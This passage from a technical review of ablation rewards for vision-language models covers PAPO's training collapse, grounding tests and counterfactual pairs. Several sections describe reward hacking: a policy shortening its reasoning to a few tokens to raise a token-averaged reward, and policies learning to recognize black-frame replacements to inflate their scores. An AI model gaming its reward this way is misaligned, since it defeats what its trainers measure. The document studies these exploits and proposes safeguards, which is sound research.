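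Average accuracy can hide a collapse. One 7B run with weak entropy penalties collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.4%, above GRPO's 58.8%. Its score on the counting benchmark had risen from 73.9% to 92.5%. Without that benchmark, its average was 55.2%, below GRPO's 56.9%.

### Four remedies for the collapse

Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the 7B model with γ at 0.02, a setting that otherwise collapses:

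| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for leaving the reference model | Prevented | 60.4% |
| Entropy penalty with the original image | Prevented | 61.1% |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Delayed | Not reported |
| Both entropy penalties | Prevented | 61.7% |

A simpler option is to lower the weight γ. The 7B model reached 60.9% without any of these remedies in a run that apparently used a γ of 0.01. That is higher than its score with the stronger reference penalty and only 0.8 points below the best result.

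The entropy penalties prevented collapse at weights of 0.03 and 0.05, but not at 0.01. Their sign also needs checking, because the paper defines entropy as log p instead of −log p. Copying that definition literally into the objective would encourage higher entropy.

The second entropy penalty probably adds nothing. According to the notes published with the *PAPO* (2025) code, the default version doesn't recompute the masked-image probabilities during the update, so the penalty on the masked side has no gradient and can't change the policy. If the published runs used this default, the 0.5-point advantage of two penalties over one is probably due to chance, and so is the delay from the masked penalty alone. However, the notes report a slight improvement from the second penalty, and no significant difference when the code recomputes the probabilities.

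### PAPO retrained on a larger model

*Evidence-RL* retrained PAPO on Qwen3.5 9B and reports a worse failure. The average over nine benchmarks fell to 41.1%, 21.4 points below the starting model. The policy got stuck in repetitive reasoning, and 58% of its responses reached the 24,000-token limit.

The developers of a competing method ran this test, under conditions quite different from those that Wang and colleagues had chosen for PAPO:

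| Setting | Wang and colleagues, 7B model | *Evidence-RL*, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | About 39,000, many on mathematics and charts | About 15,000 on objects in photographs |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Responses per question | 5 | 32 |
| Training steps | About 200 | 2,000 |
| Weight on the KL term | 0.02 | Not listed |
| Entropy penalties | 0.05 each | Not listed |

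The weight on the KL term has to be lower for larger models, so a setting that suited the 7B model might have been too high for the 9B model, especially without entropy penalties. *Evidence-RL* also lists a 64-token limit on responses during training. If that limit applied to the rerun, the policy was never trained on a complete long chain of reasoning.

These conditions don't explain the whole failure. The correctness-only run used the same data and number of steps, and its average fell by 1.2 points. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, the correctness-only run scored 73.4% and PAPO scored 14.0%. On MMMU the scores were 36.0% and 33.2%, so most of the drop there happened without PAPO's KL term.

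A response that never ends gets no credit even if the policy read the image correctly, so the low average doesn't show that PAPO made the model worse at reading images. Its scores rose on four of the nine benchmarks, including one on counting. In the same paper, the published PAPO model based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B also scored 2.6 points above its starting model. The rerun is better evidence that PAPO is fragile under new settings than that it fails in general.

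### Shortening the reasoning to raise an average

*Evidence-RL* found a loophole in its own reward, which compares the drop for an evidence region with the drops for control regions, when it applied the reward to the whole chain of reasoning. The resulting margin was averaged over the tokens, and most words in a chain have little to do with the picture, so the policy can raise the average by leaving them out.

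Suppose a response has two tokens with a margin of 1.0 each and eight connecting words with a margin of 0.1 each. The average margin is 0.28. If the policy deletes the connecting words, the average rises to 1.0, although the policy uses the picture no differently. Summing the margins would create the opposite incentive, because the full response would earn 2.8 and the short one 2.0.

The policy learned to shorten its reasoning. On counting questions, its chains averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for a policy rewarded only for its final answer. Asked how many beds were in a picture, the first policy wrote "The beds" and then "2". The second described a loft bed with an upper and a lower bunk and counted one of each before giving the same answer.

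The policy with shortened chains earned higher rewards during training but improved slightly less on the nine benchmarks (10.6 points on average, compared with 11.3). The loss was concentrated in MMMU, where its accuracy was 68.2% instead of 75.7%. It did better on FREAK, whose pictures contradict ordinary expectations (30.4% compared with 23.1%). So the shortcut removed most of the visible reasoning without clearly making the policy worse at using the picture.

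Multiplying the reward by correctness didn't prevent this, because a policy can delete its reasoning and still give the right answer.

### Safeguards that researchers have compared in training

**Tying the reward to correctness** keeps wrong or meaningless responses from earning much, however far their probability falls when the evidence is removed. Tan and colleagues' removal reward for text worked better when multiplied by correctness than when used alone. This result supports combining the two, but the comparison measured accuracy, not exploitation.

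Checking answers for correctness doesn't reveal whether the policy has lowered a correct answer's probability on the ablated input. In the toy-car example, "4" is correct in all three columns of the table.

A looser connection, like the weighting that Huang and colleagues use, may be safer because dependence on the image doesn't earn reward by itself. When *Evidence-RL* retrained both methods under the same conditions, PAPO's average fell by 21.4 points and that of Huang and colleagues' method fell by 1.8. But *Evidence-RL* proposes a competing method, and one run of each can't show that the difference in design caused the gap.

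Scoring only the final answer removes the incentive to shorten the reasoning, and the comparison of chain lengths in *Evidence-RL* directly supports this. But the score may miss the part of the response where the policy used the evidence. If the trainer keeps the reasoning while scoring the answer, the policy could increase its reward by leaving what it saw out of its reasoning. Scoring the answer without the reasoning avoids this, but can't distinguish between responses with the same answer.

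**Stopping gradients through the ablated side** means treating the ablated log-probability as a fixed number during an update, so training does not directly push it down. A scalar reward already works this way.

The evidence for this safeguard in a loss term is discouraging. PAPO's KL term and entropy penalty use the same masked-image probabilities, so the default code probably stops the gradient for both. If so, PAPO collapsed even with the safeguard in place. The policy can still change what it writes, and because it uses the same weights for the full and masked images, an update meant for one can affect the other.

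A trainer could also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model's answers on ablated inputs. This would address the exploit more directly than a reference penalty on full inputs, but it would preserve any bias the starting model had. None of the runs described here tested this penalty.

### Safeguards that rest mainly on argument

**Bounding the reward** limits what the policy can gain by doing badly on the ablated input. Three bounded scores give these results for the same invented probabilities:

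| Bounded score | Full 0.8, ablated 0.4 | Full 1.0, ablated 0.4 | Full 0.8, ablated 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh of the support drop | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Difference between the probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Support drop capped at 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two still reward exploitation more than better reading, though by a much smaller factor. The cap removes the incentive to exploit once an answer reaches it, but it also stops rewarding real improvement. With GRPO, the cap has another advantage because it can produce ties among equally correct answers, whereas tanh preserves the order of their drops and therefore their ranking.

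*Evidence-RL* bounds its margin with tanh, but its researchers did not train an unbounded version, so it isn't clear how much the bound contributed.

A frozen scorer is a copy of the model whose weights don't change during training. If it supplies the ablated probability, the policy can't lower that probability by learning to recognize black frames. Chuang and colleagues kept their citation scores fixed during training for the same reason, but did not compare this with a scorer that changed along with the policy.

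A frozen scorer creates a different loophole. Suppose its ablated probability for "4" stays at 0.4 while the policy's own probability rises from 0.8 to 0.99 out of habit, with no greater use of the photograph. The drop still grows from 0.69 to 0.91. Using the frozen copy for both probabilities avoids this, but the score then describes the copy's use of the evidence, not the policy's. Either way, the policy can still learn wording to which the frozen copy assigns low probability without the image. Updating the copy between rounds of training would keep it closer to the policy, and the trainer could repeat the bias measurements before each update.

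**Varying the replacement** makes recognizing any single one less useful to the policy. Suppose the trainer scores each answer with a black frame, a gray frame, heavy noise and an unrelated photograph, and the policy has learned to exploit only the black frame. The drop is 5.3 with the black frame and 0.69 with each of the others, so the average is 1.84, still twice what perfect reading would earn. Using the median gives 0.69, which removes the effect of the exploited replacement, but it requires several scoring passes and fails if the policy learns to recognize most of the replacements.

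Natural photographs are harder to exploit because the policy can't identify them as replacements from their appearance alone. The trainer could even use the same photograph as both a replacement and an ordinary training input. For example, a picture of a six-wheeled toy car can replace the four-wheeled one when the trainer scores "4", and it can also appear in training with the same question and "6" as the correct answer. A policy that responded to it with nonsense would raise the ablation reward but lose the reward for answering "6". The best way to lower the probability of "4" would then be to count the six wheels. The trainer would need pairs of pictures with different answers to the same question, and none of the training runs described here tested this as a defense against exploitation.

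## Testing whether the trained model uses the evidence

A higher benchmark score and a larger support drop after training are weak signs that the policy uses the evidence. The drop may have grown only because the policy does worse on the ablated input, and reinforcement learning can raise scores on visual questions without teaching a policy anything about images.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, describes reinforcement learning that used only text. Accuracy still rose by 5 points on MMMU and by 12 points on one version of MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Better reasoning helps with most questions, including those about pictures. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists.

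### Learning from gray canvases

Ye and colleagues measured how much a vision-language model learns from its training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on geometry questions for 100 steps, rewarding only correct answers. Some runs used the real pictures, while others used written captions, no picture at all, or a plain gray canvas. These are the average accuracies over three runs of each kind:

| Shown with the training questions | Tested with real pictures | Tested with no picture |
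|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Real pictures | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Captions | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Gray canvases | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Training on gray canvases produced about half as much improvement as training on real pictures. For the 7B model, the share was higher, at 0.78, based on one run of each kind. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% with real pictures and to 42.8% with gray canvases.

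On the 497 of 601 test questions where the untrained 3B model already stated its answers in a form the grader could read, gray canvases still produced 51% of the improvement. Learning to state answers in that form therefore does not by itself explain the improvement.

The 3B model trained on gray canvases scored 30.0% with pictures and 10.0% without them. It needs pictures at test time, although it can't have learned that from the training images. Needing an image and having learned from images are therefore different claims, and a trainer has to test them separately:

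- To find out whether a policy needs the image, test the same policy with and without it.
- To find out what the training images taught, train one policy with real images and another with blank ones, then test both with real images.

Judging an ablation reward also requires comparison with a policy trained on real images with the correctness reward alone. Otherwise, gains that ordinary training would have produced are attributed to the ablation reward.

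Training with the images removed or blanked out is known as blind training, and other researchers have found similar gains from it. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy improved with blank training images and even with mismatched ones. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, wrote each of 1,000 physics problems in four versions, from one entirely in text to one entirely in a picture. They trained a 4B model on other physics questions chosen because they seemed to need their images:

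| Training images | Problem in text | Problem in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Real | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Black | 20.9% | 13.0% |

The gap between the text and picture versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with real images and to 7.9 after training with black ones. Much of this growth came from higher scores overall, since the picture score stayed at roughly 60–65% of the text score. Still, neither kind of training made the model noticeably better at getting information from pictures.

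Xiang and colleagues also deleted text from the blind training questions. Blind training still raised the model's best score on MathVerse by about 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was gone, but the gain was close to zero when all of it was gone. The improvement therefore came from the question text, which lets a policy practice reasoning and learn which answers are common. On some physics benchmarks, though, training with real images worked clearly better than training with black ones.

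### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs with the same question and one changed fact, so that the correct answers differ. For example, one photograph shows a toy car with four wheels and the other shows the same car with six. Pair accuracy counts a pair only if the policy gets both answers right:

pair accuracy = (number of pairs with both answers correct) / (number of pairs).

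A policy that ignores the image scores zero, because it gives the same answer both times it receives the question, and no answer is correct for both pictures. Under ordinary accuracy, it could score 50% on these questions by always answering "4".

The proof requires the policy to answer deterministically. If a policy ignores the picture but randomly answers "4" 60% of the time and "6" 40% of the time, it gets both answers right in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs whose correct answers are 4 and 6. A trainer should therefore use the policy's most likely answer at every step instead of sampling.

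A score above zero shows that something in the picture affected the answers, though not necessarily the intended fact. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to keep the viewpoint, background and lighting the same when they edited their images, and people checked the results. But each of their pairs contains a normal picture and an edited one, so a policy could learn to avoid the usual number whenever it detects signs of editing. Ye and colleagues avoided this by having one program draw both pictures in each pair. They also checked whether simple classifiers could use file size or general image statistics to tell the pictures apart.

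In the paired tests, the geometry training improved some visual skills but not others. In one test, an arrow marked a point on a plot and the model had to give its value. Pair accuracy rose by 14.3 points after training with real pictures and by 13.8 points after training with gray canvases. In another test, the model got only the point's name and had to find it. Pair accuracy rose by 1.8 points after training with real pictures, which is consistent with no improvement, and fell by 2.8 points after training with gray canvases.

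Longer training made the model worse at finding points. Ye and colleagues ran two 400-step runs of the 3B model with real pictures and let training change the vision encoder too:

| Training step | Geometry accuracy (run 1, run 2) | Pair accuracy at finding points (run 1, run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

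Between steps 100 and 400, the geometry scores held up while pair accuracy fell by 7.0 and 5.2 points, ending below the untrained model's. Someone tracking only the geometry benchmark would have missed this decline.

The cause is unclear because these runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, including training data and reward. The effect also may not occur in larger models. In the ordinary 100-step runs, real pictures raised the 7B model's pair accuracy at finding points by 3.5 percentage points.

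### Tasks that can't be solved without the image

Ye and colleagues then built training questions that a policy can't answer reliably without looking at the picture. In one scene with eight labeled points, the policy must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the other picture of the pair, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and is still the lowest point, so the answer is 6. A policy that always answers −1 gets one of the two right but scores zero for the pair.

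Ablation would work badly here. Erasing K8 makes some other point the lowest, so the ablated picture supports a different answer instead of no answer. The drop would then depend partly on where the other points are.

The training set has three kinds of pairs in equal numbers. In some, the lowest point moves, as K8 does. In others, a different point becomes the lowest. In the rest, the picture changes but the answer stays the same, so a policy can't succeed by giving a new answer whenever anything looks different. (Not every question is about the lowest point, but all of them identify a point by a relation of this sort.)

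The 2,880 training questions are based on scenes with 8 or 12 points. Without the pictures, the untrained 7B model answered correctly in only 133 of 46,080 attempts. Ye and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with rewards for correctness and format. They scored each response separately, so the pairing affected only the data, and they used no ablation.

The policy's accuracy on new scenes with 20 points, more than any training scene had, rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Among the 50 test pairs in which the target point moved, the number with both answers right rose from 14 to 40. The training reward was above 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on separate test scenes kept rising until about step 75, so stopping when the reward leveled off would have missed much of the improvement.

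Several controls show where the improvement came from. These are the average changes on the 20-point scenes after 30 steps, all tested with real pictures and no captions:

| Training condition | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real pictures | +32.1 points |
| Gray canvases | −3.3 points |
| Real pictures with captions | +12.0 points |
| Real pictures, with the target point named in the question | +28.2 points |

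The policy trained with gray canvases almost never answered correctly during training, so it had little to learn from, which weakens that comparison. Training with captions is a better control. The policy saw the same pictures and earned about as much reward as it did with pictures alone, but the captions often revealed the answer, and it improved much less. This is good evidence that a policy learns to use the pictures when it can't earn the reward without them.

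Naming the target point worked nearly as well as describing it. In the runs that named it, the policy learned to identify the lowest point from separate questions, and it combined the two skills without training on the combination.

The training also raised pair accuracy on the earlier test of finding named points from 76.8% to 94.8%, but reading a marked value improved by only 3 to 5 points. Training on another set of constructed questions improved reading but not finding. Making the image necessary therefore doesn't determine which visual skill the policy will learn.

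### What the constructed tasks cost

Training only on constructed scenes made the 7B model worse at ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues tried mixing them with questions from ViRL39K, with one 30-step run per mixture:

| Test | Untrained | ViRL39K only | One-third constructed | All constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-point scenes (development set) | 47.0% | 46.0% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| Held-out ViRL39K questions | 50.9% | 54.8% | 51.9% | 41.9% |
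| MathVista | 68.2% | Not reported | 69.6% | 53.2% |
| BLINK, a test of visual perception | 53.6% | Not reported | 54.7% | 45.7% |

The one-third mixture kept most of the gain on constructed scenes without lowering the ordinary scores, but it scored about three points lower on ViRL39K than training on ViRL39K alone. Training only on constructed scenes mostly hurt performance on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The constructed questions aren't multiple choice, so the policy may have become less likely to answer by choosing from a list.

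This approach requires a way to change the evidence and know the new correct answer. Doing this is easy with a program that draws points, but much harder with medical scans or photographs of crowded streets. The approach also doesn't suit questions that people can reasonably answer from general knowledge. So far, Ye and colleagues have shown the training effect only with coordinate plots.

An ablation reward doesn't need counterfactual versions of photographs, so it may still be useful where making such pairs is impractical. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same questions. Training could also use both, since an ablation reward changes the scoring and counterfactual pairs change the data.

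### When the evidence is missing

The trained model in *Evidence-RL* answered "Cannot determine from image" when it was asked for the mass of a cement truck and shown a blank image. This answer counted as wrong on ScienceQA, and it can reasonably be read in two ways.

*Evidence-RL* treats the response as a success, because a model trained to rely on images shouldn't answer from habit when it can't see one. Asadi and colleagues likewise argue that a grounded model should decline and ask for the missing image. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they hadn't supplied, its common answers included melanoma and a serious type of heart attack. If a patient's upload fails, a confident diagnosis is much worse than a request to upload the image again.

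The other reading is that the model failed, because general knowledge is enough to answer the question. Nobody needs a photograph to know that a cement truck can't weigh 20 pounds. A policy that declines whenever it sees a blank frame has learned to react to the frame rather than to judge whether it has enough evidence to answer.

The second reading fits the cement truck question better, while the first is right for questions about what a particular picture shows. The best response would say that the image is blank and still answer 20 tons. *Evidence-RL* attributes its modest gains on ScienceQA (0.8 to 5.5 points across four models) partly to such cases, but doesn't report how many there were.

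A trainer can look for this problem by asking the policy the same general-knowledge questions with a blank image and with no image. If the policy answers correctly only when there is no image, the blank image is making it decline.

The trainer also has to read the responses, because a low score on blank images doesn't always mean that the policy declined to answer. On gray canvases, the 7B models in the study by Ye and colleagues usually answered "0" to the coordinate questions, which was never correct. They declined only when there was no image.

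### Tests to run after training

A trainer should run the same tests on the starting model, the policy trained with the ablation reward, and a policy trained on correctness alone. The test questions should be new, and the trainer shouldn't use them to choose a checkpoint.

**One test is to score the answers with replacements that training didn't use.** If training used black patches, the test could use strong blur, gray frames and unrelated photographs. It helps to record the answer's log-probability separately for the full and ablated inputs. If the drop between them grew during training only with black patches, the policy has probably learned to recognize the patches. If it grew with every replacement, the policy may be using the image more, but it may also have become sensitive to any disturbance. For a reward based on regions, control regions can help distinguish these two explanations,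 as they did when *Evidence-RL* tested its signal.

**Changing one fact in a natural image** is the most direct test, because both pictures look normal and the policy has to give a different correct answer for each. The trainer should also sort the wrong answers. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) separates habitual answers, which follow the usual fact, from vague or uncommitted ones, because a policy can give fewer habitual answers just by becoming less certain. With 200 pairs, a pair accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so detecting small improvements requires a larger test set.

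The same idea works when the evidence includes text. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) pairs a case where the image shows A and the document says B with a case where the two are swapped. A policy that follows the image answers A and then B, while one that follows the document answers B and then A. A policy biased toward one answer gives that answer both times.

One test changes something in the picture that doesn't affect the answer. Repainting a toy car or putting it on a different table doesn't change how many wheels it has, so the model should give the same count. Both answers also have to be correct, because a policy that ignores the picture would never change its answer. After 100 steps on the constructed tasks, accuracy on pairs with an irrelevant change rose from 44% to 86%.

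**Remove the input.** Try leaving the image out without comment, replacing it with a blank frame and telling the policy that it is missing, because models can react differently to each. For multiple-choice questions, the trainer should correct for guessing:

share of accuracy kept = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

Without this correction, the untrained 3B model appears to keep 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. With the correction, the figures are 27% and 66%, so BLINK depends on its images much more than that part of MathVerse does.

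Repeating each question also helps identify lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra was asked which side of a player a puck had passed. It guessed correctly on one attempt without the media, but answered incorrectly on all three attempts with them.

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the filter keeps questions on which the model's usual guess is wrong. Scores on the remaining questions can be used to compare the models used for filtering, but they don't measure a model's general visual ability.

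A correct answer without the image doesn't prove that the policy ignores the image when it has one. The policy could count the four wheels in a photograph and also guess "4" without it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model answering without an image may either rely on the wording of the question or form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Removing clues from the wording would help only in the first case. The paper reports patterns in the models' internal activity that fit this idea, but doesn't show that those patterns cause the answers.

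This table uses invented numbers to show how results might look for a policy trained against black frames. The pairs and the repainted cars involve counting wheels, and the last column covers questions like the one about the cement truck.

| Policy | Average drop, black frames | Average drop, other toy-car photos | Pairs with both answers right | Right before and after repainting | General-knowledge questions right with a blank frame |
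|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.1 | 0.3 | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Counts the wheels | 2.2 | 1.5 | 75% | 88% | 89% |
| Recognizes black frames | 5.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 80% | 15% |
| Reacts to any change | 2.5 | 1.4 | 33% | 45% | 70% |

The policy that recognizes black frames has by far the largest drop under the training replacement, but it reads pictures no better than the starting model and has stopped answering questions it used to get right. The policy that reacts to any change looks almost as good as the counting policy on both drops. The two differ most clearly on the pairs and the repainted cars, and less on the general-knowledge questions.

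If both drops grow but pair accuracy stays at 30%, the policy may only have become more confident in the answers it already gave. If pair accuracy rises just as much for the policy trained on correctness alone, the ablation reward probably wasn't responsible. Good results on wheels don't guarantee good results on colors or labels, so each type of question needs its own pairs.
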